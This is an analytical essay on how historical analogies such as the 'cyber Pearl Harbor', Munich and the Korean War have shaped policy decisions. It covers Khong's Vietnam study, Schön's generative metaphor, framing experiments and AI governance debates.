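# How historical analogies in political rhetoric have shaped the governance of cyber security, biotechnology and AI

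## What a historical analogy does in a policy argument

A historical analogy is an argument that a new case resembles a known past case, and that people should therefore understand or handle it the same way. Politicians and officials often argue like this about technologies that few of their listeners know well. They have compared a large attack on computer networks to Pearl Harbor, biological weapons to the atomic bomb, and a national programme for artificial intelligence to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US effort that built the first atomic bombs. Some scholars think these comparisons influence which institutions governments build and which risks they neglect, while others think that interests and events would have produced much the same institutions anyway.

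On 11 October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, told business executives in New York that enemies could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities and shut down the power grid (Panetta 2012, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*). In the worst case, they would do several of these things at once and add a physical attack. He said the combined result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which he explained as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life".

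### The parts of the comparison

Psychologists call the more familiar situation in an analogy the base or source, and the situation people want to understand the target (Gentner and Smith, *Analogical Reasoning*, 2012). Panetta's source was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and his target was a future attack through computer networks. The mapping is the list of features of the source that a speaker matches to features of the target. An entailment is a further conclusion that a listener takes on by accepting the analogy, such as "we need a military command".

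Gentner and Smith call that last part a candidate inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that the accepted similarities support the conclusion, strongly or weakly, but do not make it certain. For example, agreeing that a cyber attack could come suddenly does not establish whether armed forces could stop it.

Panetta spelled out only some of the parallels in his analogy: destruction, death, paralysis, shock and a new sense of vulnerability. His listeners had to supply the rest from what they knew of 1941.

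### Pearl Harbor, feature by feature

On Sunday 7 December 1941, Japan sent 353 aircraft from six carriers, in two waves, to attack the US naval base at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and nearby airfields. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pearl Harbor Attack*, they sank five battleships, damaged three more and destroyed 188 planes. The attack left 2,403 Americans dead or missing and 1,178 wounded, while Japan lost fewer than 100 men. The Japanese missed the American aircraft carriers, which were away from the harbor, and spared the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base. The US Navy later raised and repaired all but three of the damaged ships.

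Most people remember Pearl Harbor as a surprise, which implies a policy of early warning, forces on constant alert and perhaps authority to respond without waiting for orders. Cyber attacks also come as a surprise, perhaps with even less warning. In his chapter of Goldman and Arquilla's *Cyber Analogies* (2014), a collection written for US Cyber Command, James Wirtz, who writes on the theory of surprise attack, expected between a few days' and a few seconds' notice. But he also thinks the popular picture of 1941 is wrong. Relations between Japan and the United States had long been worsening, the US Navy had rehearsed a carrier strike on Oahu in its war games, and senior admirals had protested against basing the fleet there. Wirtz concludes that a cyber Pearl Harbor would also grow out of a political conflict, with a weaker state using it to hold off American forces while it seized something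 by conventional means. On that reading, officials should watch their relations with hostile governments at least as closely as their network traffic.

The attacker in 1941 was a state, with a territory, a navy and a government that could be deterred or defeated. That suggests relying on the armed forces and a policy of retaliation. But a cyber attacker might not be a state. Panetta himself spoke of "an aggressor nation or extremist group". Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, which traced 25 years of American usage, found that officials were often unclear about who would carry out the attack. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), the cyber policy specialist Adam Segal said the current wave of attacks probably came from a mix of individual hackers, criminals and states, and that working out who did what usually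 takes days or weeks.

The analogy also suggests a single day of physical destruction, which encourages officials to protect the sites whose loss would cripple the country and to plan for one terrible event. So far, events have not fitted that picture well. The worst real case that Panetta could cite was Shamoon, a virus that ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, and he mentioned no deaths. In November 2026 a run of failures hit Microsoft, several airlines and JPMorgan Chase, but US officials blamed neither hostile governments nor criminal gangs. The apparent cause was a rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. Segal said that the hacks of government agencies reported around the same time looked more like data theft or espionage than attempts to disrupt, though he thought that Iranian hackers, who would care more about disruption, might be behind some of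 them. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruption will become a way of life. None of this rules out a catastrophic attack, but a government that planned only for one would miss most of what has happened so far, as well as the continuing disruption that both camps expect.

The United States had warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. At 3:42 that morning the minesweeper USS Condor reported a periscope, and the destroyer USS Ward sank a small Japanese submarine more than an hour before the aircraft struck, according to the U.S. Department of War. American intelligence could also read secret Japanese codes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, Wohlstetter (1962) concluded in *Pearl Harbor* that the country was unprepared despite so many warnings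 because officials could not pick out the important signals from a mass of conflicting and mistaken information.

Cyber security lacks repairs more than warnings, although the usual policy lesson is to collect more intelligence and share it faster. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies said publicly that AI models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). More than 100 signatories gave a similar warning in an open letter (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Panetta did ask Congress to let companies pass threat information to the government without fear of lawsuits, but in the same speech he complained that "too few companies have invested in even basic cybersecurity".

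Wirtz draws a different lesson from the same failure, that a warning helps only if the response fits the threat. Commanders in Hawaii responded to warnings of war with precautions against sabotage, which left their bases more exposed to air attack. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted by Powell's Books. He feared "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about familiar dangers instead of likely ones, and by 2012 Pearl Harbor had itself become a familiar danger.

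The last feature of the Pearl Harbor analogy is national mobilisation. The National Archives' *Tally Sheet of the House of Representatives Vote* records that President Roosevelt signed the declaration of war 28 hours after the first Japanese planes appeared on a radar screen in Hawaii. The House had voted 388 to 1 and the Senate, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, 82 to 0. A speaker who recalls this is usually asking for the same unity without an attack. Panetta wanted Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which was stuck in what he called "legislative and political gridlock", and he also invoked a second attack, telling his audience that "this is a pre-9/11 moment". But a real cyber attack might not produce that unity. Emily Goldman, John Surdu and Michael Warner, in another chapter of *Cyber Analogies*, suggest that an enemy might choose cyber weapons because they would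 be less "mobilizing" than a terrorist attack with mass casualties. If they are right, the analogy fails on mobilisation, the feature that makes it useful in a speech.

Even a close match between Pearl Harbor and a cyber attack would not determine which policy to adopt. Panetta used Pearl Harbor to argue for a largely civilian law that would set baseline security standards for power plants, water treatment and gas pipelines. He gave the Department of Homeland Security the lead at home and described his own department's part as "a supporting role", although Cyber Command was already three years old. Wirtz concluded from the attack that the United States needed deterrence by denial, which means persuading an enemy that an attack would not work, for instance by training units to fight with degraded networks. Goldman, Surdu and Warner considered the Japanese view, in which American sanctions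 had made war seem unavoidable, and asked whether the creation of Cyber Command might push an adversary to strike early. One could also cite the ships that the navy repaired to argue for spending on recovery. These lessons differ because each relies on different features of Pearl Harbor.

### Analogy, metaphor and precedent

An analogy is a stated comparison, whereas a metaphor describes one thing as if it were another without arguing that the two are alike. Panetta's speech also contains many metaphors. He called the internet "a battlefield of the future" and cyberspace a new "domain" to secure, after land, sea, air and outer space. The political scientist Jordan Branch uses the term "foundational metaphor" for an unstated comparison built into a label such as "cyberspace domain".

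A precedent is an existing design that people copy. It can be legal, as when Panetta promised that cyber operations would follow the law of armed conflict, which the military already applied elsewhere. It can also be institutional, as when proposals for governing AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

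These devices are open to criticism in different ways. A critic can answer "this is like Pearl Harbor" by naming a feature that does not match. The label "domain" is harder to object to because nobody has offered an argument for it. A copied design includes definitions and procedures that may stay in place after everyone has forgotten the original comparison. In practice, the devices overlap. *AI is Like…*, a survey of AI comparisons by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably, since research in cognitive science suggests that people process both in similar ways. The distinction still matters for tracing influence on policy, because a stated comparison leaves reasons on the record and a label usually does not.

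### Why new technologies attract analogies

One reason people use historical analogies is that they lack direct cases to study. An insurer can price fire insurance from the records of thousands of earlier fires, but when Wirtz wrote in 2014, no strategic surprise attack with a significant cyber component had occurred. People who must plan for such an attack have to reason from other kinds of events.

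Uncertainty makes historical analogies more appealing. Goldman and Arquilla argue that cyberspace has too many actors, with relations too complex, for anyone to give definitive guidance about the future, but that a carefully developed analogy at least makes that future manageable to think about. *Another Munich crisis?*, a foreign policy essay in The Strategist, is less flattering. It agrees that history may be all people have to go on in a crisis, but adds that those who reach for historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners who already know what they want to conclude.

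People do not necessarily recall the best case either. In the review *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports early findings that people tend to recall cases that share surface features with the present one more than cases that share its underlying structure. Other researchers later disputed those findings. If the findings hold, the prospect of a sudden attack would tend to remind people of a famous sudden attack, whether or not the two work in the same way.

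Officials also have to persuade people who lack technical knowledge. Goldman and Arquilla's project set out to help "very senior, busy, responsible people" follow a fast-moving subject. Mentioning Pearl Harbor is much quicker than explaining how control systems in a water plant can fail. But in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, Betz and Stevens (2013) group Pearl Harbor and 9/11 comparisons under threat inflation and warn that such language can channel thinking in misleading directions. At the time, an op-ed on the Brookings website also criticized Panetta's speech, calling it "another helping of heated rhetoric" and noting that the supposedly declassified details had been public since August.

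### Maas's survey of AI analogies

AI has attracted unusually many comparisons. Maas collected 55 and sorted them into five groups, by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk). Most are metaphors, and only a handful refer to a past event or an earlier technology, such as nuclear weapons, electricity or the industrial revolution.

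Each comparison draws attention to some policies and away from others. Officials who compare AI to nuclear weapons will think about arms races and proliferation, while those who compare it to electricity will think about who gains and loses as it spreads through the economy. Treating AI systems as products makes product-safety law seem like the natural tool, but Maas points out that this law may miss risks that arise while a system is still in development.

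Maas distinguishes five stages at which such comparisons can affect policy:

- **Innovation.** Engineers kept faith with electric cars in the early 2000s partly, some researchers argue, because they had come to see the car as a "computer on wheels".
- **The study of impacts.** The comparison between software code and legal text drew lawyers into research on what code does in society.
- **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by stressing the injuries that these weapons cause. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
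- **Policymaking.** Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops influenced the early debate on nanotechnology.
- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators call the software a collage tool, which suggests copying. Some on the other side prefer an art inspector who only takes measurements, which suggests fair use.

The list is more useful for finding possible effects than for judging their size. Much of it relies on other scholars' readings of single cases, where the effect of the analogy is hard to separate from other influences. The one experiment Maas describes found a modest effect. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

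Accounts of Cyber Command's creation show how easily claims about what language caused can shift. Maas writes that the military's habit of calling cyberspace a domain had strong institutional consequences, including support for the new command. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his work, says that the language "helped justify" the military's role, but language can help justify a decision without having helped cause it.

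On the steering view, analogies change what decision makers choose and what institutions they build. On the justification view, officials choose analogies to defend decisions they have already made for other reasons. Some writers, including Goldman and Arquilla, think analogies help when people develop them carefully and test them against the new case. Lawson and Middleton, writing in C4ISRNET, argue that some analogies, including the cyber Pearl Harbor, do enough harm that officials should drop them.

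## The view that analogies steer decisions

The most detailed case that analogies steer decisions concerns the Vietnam War. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to examine how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to South Vietnam. He concluded that comparisons with earlier conflicts, above all the Korean War of 1950–53, helped determine both decisions.

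His explanation starts from psychology. People store what they know about past events in simplified patterns, which psychologists call schemas. When a new event resembles one of these patterns, people use it to interpret what they see and fill in what they don't know, and they tend to keep using it despite contrary evidence. So even before comparing any policies, an official who thinks of Vietnam as another Korea will read the same intelligence report differently from one who is thinking of France's defeat there in 1954.

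Khong lists six ways an analogy can help officials. It can help them define the situation, assess the stakes and find a response. It can also help them judge how likely that response is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, gives the example of the 1938 Munich agreement, in which the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Adolf Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia. Americans of Johnson's generation concluded that giving way to a dictator only leads to a worse war later. Anyone who accepts a comparison with Munich therefore already has a view of the opponent, the stakes and the right response. The prediction that force will succeed comes from the claim, which nobody can check, that Hitler would have stopped if Britain had been firmer. Khong thinks this is part of the analogy's appeal,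 because it lets policymakers insert the outcome they expect.

### Korea as the model for Vietnam

Munich was an argument for resisting, but it was little help to someone planning a limited war next door to China. The Korean War was a much closer parallel. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American-led United Nations forces drove the invaders back and pushed into the North, and China then entered the war to stop them. After more than two further years of fighting, an armistice left the country divided along roughly the same line as before.

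Vietnam also had a Communist north and a non-Communist south. By 1965 the north was supporting Viet Cong guerrillas against an unstable southern government. On 21 July Johnson and his advisers met to discuss Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's proposal to raise the American force from about 75,000 to 175,000. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, handwritten by a presidential aide, give a good idea of how they reasoned.

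Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea defined it as an attack by one state on another, with the Soviet Union and China behind it. In Korea that had been largely true. Robinson (2011), in *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars*, recounts that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, asked Stalin in 1949 for permission to invade and received it only in 1950. Soviet staff officers planned the invasion, and the Soviet Union supplied the tanks. From November 1950 China made the military decisions. In 1951 China and North Korea both wanted to stop fighting, but Stalin refused and they carried on. The Vietnamese Communist movement, by contrast, had local roots, and scholarly critics of the war argue that it followed its own calculations rather than those of Moscow or Beijing. The difference mattered in practice because a war that foreign powers direct may end when those powers tire of it.

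This definition of the war also made defeat seem more dangerous. If a single bloc was testing the United States, losing in Vietnam would encourage it everywhere. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia when the Korean War began, told the July meeting that if the Communists saw America abandon its commitment, "I don't know where they will stay their hand". In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, an excerpt from his 1971 memoir, Johnson says that Rusk's worry was much on his own mind. Johnson expected Communist control to spread at least as far as Singapore, and he thought an American retreat would open the way to a third world war.

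The Korean analogy suggested sending troops, as the United States had done in 1950. Sending troops also seemed morally right, because it meant defending the victim of an attack. Johnson wrote of doing what was necessary "to resist aggression" and of keeping the word of three presidents. Even George Ball, the under secretary of state and the main opponent of McNamara's plan, told the meeting that he did not think the United States was in a bad moral position. But the moral comparison was weaker than it looked. Robinson notes that the United States had a UN mandate in Korea and faced international criticism over Vietnam.

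Korea also gave officials some reason to think that limited force could work. Many American officers believed that bombing had brought the Communists to terms. General Otto Weyland, who had led the air campaign, said in 1954 that the Communists had wanted peace "to get airpower off their back". In the official air force history of 1961, Robert Futrell credited a year of attacks on supplies, airfields and power stations with making the war too expensive to continue. One early raid on hydroelectric plants had cut off 90% of North Korea's power. On the ground, General Matthew Ridgway had used small attacks to wear the enemy down, without trying to win the war outright.

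These methods depended on local conditions. Robinson describes a conventional war in Korea, where aircraft accounted for 70% of the enemy tanks, trucks and artillery destroyed, and the peninsula's shape and poor transport links made it easier to cut off supplies. China was fighting outside its own territory and spent about half its revenues on the war in 1951, so it had good reasons to want to leave. The Vietnamese Communists were fighting for their own country, at first largely as guerrillas, and had nowhere else to go.

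The last of the six tasks is to warn of dangers, and the danger drawn from Korea was Chinese intervention. American troops had advanced into North Korea and ended up fighting the Chinese army. An account published by History News Network describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, considering a heavy bombing campaign against North Vietnam. They asked the Central Intelligence Agency to estimate whether China would enter the war as it had in Korea. The agency's main conclusion was that nobody could accurately predict what the Chinese or Russians would do. Without a usable forecast, officials had more reason to rely on the Korean precedent.

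### Why Johnson chose gradual escalation

At the end of the July discussions, Johnson set out five options for his advisers. Khong argues that the Korean analogy explains why Johnson rejected four of them.

| Option | What the Korean comparison suggested |
|---|---|
| Bomb North Vietnam with the Strategic Air Command | China might enter the war, as it did in 1950 |
| Withdraw | Aggression would succeed and the Communists would try it elsewhere |
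| Keep the existing force and accept the losses | The South would fall slowly, although America had saved South Korea |
| Call up the reserves, declare an emergency and go on a war footing | China and the Soviet Union might become more involved |
| Give commanders the men and supplies they said they needed | A limited war could preserve the South, as it had in Korea |

Johnson chose the last option. He said he avoided a war footing because North Vietnam would then ask China and Russia for help, and they "would be forced into increasing aid". He also decided against calling up large numbers of reserves, to avoid making "threatening noises" to either country.

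Khong thinks the Korean analogy explains more than the usual alternatives do. One alternative is containment, the American policy of preventing Communism from spreading. Containment explains why Johnson did not withdraw, but not why he chose against heavier bombing or full mobilisation, which would also have served that policy. The Korean analogy gives reasons both to fight and to hold back. Khong explains in the same way Johnson's earlier decision to increase the bombing in steps rather than order an intense campaign from the start.

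Some of Khong's evidence is private, which makes it less open to the objection that politicians mention famous wars to win over the public and say little about their real reasons. Khong reports that during his deliberations Johnson wrote a note, meant only for himself, that read "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand". His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him. Johnson's resistance is consistent with people holding on to a schema despite contrary arguments, but he may also have already made up his mind.

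There is some evidence that officials acquire their analogies before they form their policies, which would support the steering view. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that leaders tend to pick events they experienced themselves, events that marked their generation, and the last war their country fought. Ball fits the pattern, because he had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s. In July 1965 he asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid open battle, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere.

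Later presidents have also reasoned this way in private. At a National Security Council meeting the day after the 9/11 attacks, George W. Bush was frustrated that his advisers were thinking about the 1991 Gulf War, which he considered "the wrong analogy". He was thinking of Vietnam, but he and his colleagues took different lessons from it. According to Mumford, who draws on the journalist Bob Woodward's reporting, Bush worried about losing public support, Colin Powell about the lack of a coherent strategy, and Donald Rumsfeld about pauses in the bombing. Knowing which war an official has in mind is therefore not enough to predict what he will recommend.

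The record of the July 1965 meeting poses similar difficulties for Khong. Ball used Korea to argue against escalation, calling it a "galling" experience and showing Johnson a chart of how public support had changed as Korean casualties rose. Johnson asked whether pulling out of Korea would be akin to pulling out of Vietnam. "It is not analogous", answered a speaker identified in the notes only as Bundy (the brothers McGeorge and William Bundy both attended), because Korea had a status quo and Vietnam did not. These men could evidently examine a comparison and reject it when they wanted to.

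McNamara and Wheeler did not promise victory, either. They argued that with the existing force, the United States would "lose slowly instead of rapidly", and that more troops would stabilise the situation. A few days later, at Camp David, Johnson's friend Clark Clifford told him that the war was unwinnable and that China would send "volunteers" if North Vietnam ran out of men. Clifford was also worried about Chinese intervention, but concluded that the United States should quietly look for a way out.

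So the analogy explains why Johnson limited the war better than it explains any confidence that he would win it. But he may also have avoided a war footing because he wanted Congress to pay for his domestic programs. The Office of the Historian's notes end with him complaining that the press ignored his "economic and health projects".

An exchange in 1968 is stronger evidence for Khong. Clifford, the incoming secretary of defense, asked Wheeler for the plan for victory, and Wheeler said there was none. The enemy was supposed to reach a point where it could no longer bear its losses, but Wheeler would not estimate when. Robinson traces this idea of a breaking point to Korea, and thinks that by 1968 officials had forgotten why they had chosen the strategy. If they had picked the analogy only to defend the policy, they would probably still have had a defence ready. However, Wheeler also blamed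 the restrictions on how the army could fight, and attrition may have been the only option left after Johnson ruled out anything likely to provoke China.

### Schön on naming the problem

The officials in Khong's study stated at least some of their comparisons openly, so Ball and Mansfield could dispute them. Donald Schön, a philosopher who taught urban planning, was interested in comparisons that nobody states. In his essay *Generative Metaphor* (1979), he argued that the hard part of social policy is usually deciding what the problem is, which he called problem setting. People often set the problem by telling a story about what is wrong, and a metaphor in the story already points to the solution.

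Schön's main example is American urban renewal in the 1950s. Planners described poor neighbourhoods as "blighted". In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the US Supreme Court allowed the authorities in Washington, DC to clear such an area, including its sound buildings. Justice William Douglas wrote about the district's health and compared its tendency to decay to a congenital disease. If a neighbourhood is diseased, repairing one house at a time will not cure it, and the sensible course is to remove the blight and redesign the whole area.

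Other writers saw similar neighbourhoods as natural communities, where people felt at home and had friends and relatives nearby. On that description, clearance destroys what most needs protecting. Both sides could agree about the number of broken windows and still disagree about what to do, because they considered different facts important. Schön thought more data would not settle such a dispute. He wanted people to notice the metaphor and ask where it failed to fit.

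He found the same pattern in debates about social services. Officials who call services "fragmented" will naturally want to integrate them, since a fragment is a piece of something that was once whole. The same services would not seem to need fixing if officials called them "autonomous".

Metaphors can also help people solve problems. Schön gives the example of researchers trying to find out why a paintbrush with synthetic bristles applied paint unevenly. One of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The others had thought of a brush as carrying paint on its surface, but now they looked at the spaces between the bristles, through which the paint flows. They noticed that natural bristles bend in a gradual curve while the synthetic ones bent at a sharp angle, so they tried to make the synthetic bristles curve too. The example fits the view that analogies steer decisions, because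 the metaphor came before the solution and changed what the researchers looked at.

In urban renewal, it is less clear whether the label or the policy came first. A city government that already wanted to clear land for new building had a strong reason to call it blighted, particularly once the courts had accepted blight as a ground for taking property. Schön shows that the name fits the policy, but it would also fit if people had chosen it to suit the policy. Jordan Branch's work on the label "cyberspace domain" raises the same question.

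### What the experiments found

Nobody can observe how a president who had never heard of the Korean War would have handled Vietnam in 1965, but psychologists can test the effect of analogies on a small scale by giving people the same problem with different comparisons.

Thomas Gilovich (1981) asked students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive totalitarian state threatened a small democratic neighbour. The basic facts were the same for everyone, but he varied details that had no bearing on the decision. Some students read about refugees escaping in railway boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, details meant to recall the Second World War. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, meant to recall Vietnam. The students with the Second World War cues recommended more forceful intervention, yet they did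 not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did.

This is close to what Khong describes, and it supports the idea that superficial similarities can influence a judgement about war. But the participants were students with no responsibility for the outcome, and nobody offered them a different comparison, as George Ball had done for the policymakers.

The best-known experiments on metaphor, which Maas cites, are in Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read one of two short reports about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The reports gave the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. Participants then said in their own words what the city should do.

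In the first experiment, with 485 participants, 74% of those who read a report describing crime as a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer prison sentences. The figure was 56% among those whose report described crime as a virus, and the rest were more inclined to look for root causes and propose social reforms. In a second experiment, which changed only one word of the report, the figures were 71% and 54%. When asked which part of the report had influenced them, most participants in the first experiment pointed to the crime statistics, and only 15 of the 485 mentioned the metaphor.

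The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, and merely getting people to think about the word "beast" or "virus" before they read the report made no difference either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to organise the information that follows. If they are right, a comparison should matter most when an issue is new and people have not yet formed a view.

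Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) suspected that the original design had not ruled out other explanations. They ran four experiments, adding a version of the report with no metaphor. They also tested versions without the other figurative phrases that might have supported the main metaphor. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's policy preferences both before and after reading to see whether anyone had changed their mind.

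They found no effect of the metaphor. Participants moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whether the report called it a beast, a virus or neither. This weakens the case for the steering view, because it suggests that raising a frightening subject may influence opinion more than the comparison used to describe it. People who hear a speech about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" also learn that trains and power stations are vulnerable, which might by itself raise support for action.

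Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with a new study of how people classified the policy options, followed by two more experiments. They found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work, so older assumptions about which answers people would favour no longer held. With updated materials, they again found that the metaphor influenced people's choices. The effect therefore seems real in some conditions, but it is small enough to depend on the exact wording of the options and on what people already think, which is far from showing that the choice of metaphor determines the policy.

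In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment on AI with 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about competition with China, a warning about the risks of an AI arms race, a message about humanity's common interests, or no message. Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, one calling for more American investment in military AI and the other for cooperation with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

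People who had read the arms race warning agreed more with cooperation than with military investment, while the other groups agreed with the two statements about equally. So talk of an arms race does not necessarily make people want to win one, and here it seems to have made the two policies look more like alternatives. The survey was run more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when most respondents had probably thought little about AI policy, and their views may be harder to change now.

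### From a survey answer to an institution

All of these experiments measured what individuals said shortly after reading a short text. Drawing conclusions about institutions from them requires several further inferences, and there is little evidence for each.

Officials usually know more than survey respondents and hear from people who disagree with them. At the July 1965 meeting Johnson repeatedly asked Ball for an alternative, and his advisers brought up Munich, Korea and the French war within a few hours. Competing comparisons might cancel each other out, so a survey could overstate how much an analogy affects officials. But officials may hear the same comparison for years from colleagues they trust, and a single paragraph about Addison could understate that effect.

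A change in opinion also has to be large enough to alter the outcome. In the first experiment, support for enforcement was 18 percentage points higher with the beast metaphor, but a vote would have gone the same way in both groups. If support had been 41% without the beast metaphor, the same difference would have given enforcement a majority. An analogy is therefore most likely to matter when a decision is close or rests with one undecided person.

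None of these experiments asked people to design an institution, so they offer no direct evidence that a comparison with Pearl Harbor would lead to a military command rather than a civilian regulator. A person who wants "more enforcement" has not said whether the money should go to city police, a federal agency or the army, what powers that body should have, or who should supervise it. Legislators, budget officials and rival departments settle those questions over months or years.

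The experiments do help in interpreting the historical record. Most of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's participants did not know that the metaphor had influenced them, and Gilovich's students did not report seeing a closer resemblance to the war they had been reminded of. Former officials may be no better at recognizing what influenced them, so memoirs and interviews, including some of Khong's, are weaker evidence than they appear. An official may sincerely but wrongly deny that an analogy affected him, or may credit it for a decision he would have made anyway. Dated records of what officials said before they decided are more useful, as are features of a policy that made sense in the old case but not in the new one, such as waiting for North Vietnam to reach the breaking point that China had reached in Korea.

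## The view that analogies justify decisions already made

Sceptics think Khong has the sequence backwards. On their account, a politician first takes a position, usually out of ideology, party loyalty or the interests of an organisation, and then looks for a past event that supports it. One is nearly always available. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote in 1974 that the past is "an enormous grab bag with a prize for everybody", a line that David and Prémont use as the epigraph to *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*.

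A politician who already wants to stop an invading army may sincerely see another Hitler in its leader. But the sceptics claim that, without the example of Munich, the politician would have supported the same policy and given a different reason for it.

The sceptics' account is hard to tell apart from Khong's. According to Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*, the Munich analogy figured prominently both in American decisions to intervene during the Cold War and in the public rationales for them. Khong would expect to find it in both places, but a sceptic could too, since an official with a good public justification may well repeat it to colleagues.

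### Congress and the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in January 1991 Congress had to decide whether to authorise President George H. W. Bush to use force. Supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents feared another Vietnam. Researchers could therefore study several hundred politicians answering the same question at the same time, with two famous analogies supporting opposite answers.

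Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, used the episode to test whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies had influenced members' decisions. They concluded that ideology and partisanship determined the choices, and that members mostly used the analogies afterwards to justify them. Members also split along party lines in which analogies they used, which Taylor and Rourke took as a sign that the use was strategic. Their test is more direct than Khong's in one respect, because it compares many decision makers instead of reconstructing the reasoning of a few.

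The vote shows how much party mattered. The House approved the resolution by 250 to 183, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, and the Senate by 52 to 47. Republicans supported it almost unanimously. *The War Will Hurt the Democrats*, an opinion column in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, complained that only 86 Democrats in the House and 10 in the Senate joined them.

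Those 96 Democrats are a reason for some caution about the finding. One of them was Stephen Solarz, a Brooklyn congressman whom the column describes as a longtime dove. When House and Senate Democrats discussed the crisis before Christmas, 29 speakers opposed a resolution authorising force and only Solarz defended the president's position. Someone who knew only his party and his record would not have expected this. Exceptions like him do not refute a general pattern, but the Senate would have rejected the resolution if three senators had changed sides, so an analogy that left almost everyone unmoved could still have decided the result.

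The origin of the members' ideology is also unclear. Many Democrats had become wary of military force because of Vietnam. If the war had shaped their outlook twenty years earlier, a study that attributes their 1991 votes to ideology will miss part of the war's influence. Taylor and Rourke's result is good evidence that mentioning Vietnam in the debate changed few votes, but weaker evidence that the memory of Vietnam had no effect.

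Members of Congress also had a simpler task than Lyndon Johnson did in 1965. They could vote for or against a policy the president had already prepared, and party loyalty is a good guide to a choice like that. It is less useful to an official who has to decide how many troops to send or which department should command them.

### Structural constraints on Johnson

The political scientist Gavan Duffy criticised Khong for underrating structural constraints, the limits that a leader's situation places on his choices whatever he believes. By 1965 Johnson had inherited commitments from earlier presidents, and he needed votes in Congress for his domestic programmes. China, which bordered North Vietnam, had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. If these pressures left a limited war as the only option, a president who had never thought about Korea would also have fought one.

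Khong responds to structural explanations as he does to explanations based on containment. He argues that constraints narrowed Johnson's options but did not determine his choice, and that the Korean analogy explains why Johnson preferred a gradual build-up to the other policies still open to him.

The disagreement is hard to settle because some of the constraints on Johnson were also lessons from Korea. China had an army and a border with Vietnam whatever analogy officials used, which supports Duffy's case. But officials judged the danger of Chinese intervention partly by what China had done in Korea in 1950, which supports Khong's. Johnson's wish to protect his domestic programmes is a rival explanation that is easier to separate from the analogy, because that wish did not come from Korea. It can explain why he avoided a war footing, but it explains less well why he increased the bombing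 in steps.

### "Just a funding term"

John Robb, a former US Air Force pilot who writes about new kinds of warfare, put the sceptics' argument about technology bluntly. In a December 2012 Christian Science Monitor article, *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, he called digital Pearl Harbor "just a funding term", a way to get money for military and cyber security budgets. He thought the term had no real relevance while nuclear weapons still dominated the world.

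Research on organisations gives this view some support. David and Prémont cite work by Brändström and colleagues, who argue that policymakers are more likely to use an analogy when it fits their organisation's routines or interests. A defence department, for example, has an interest in comparing a new threat to a military attack, because an attack justifies defence spending.

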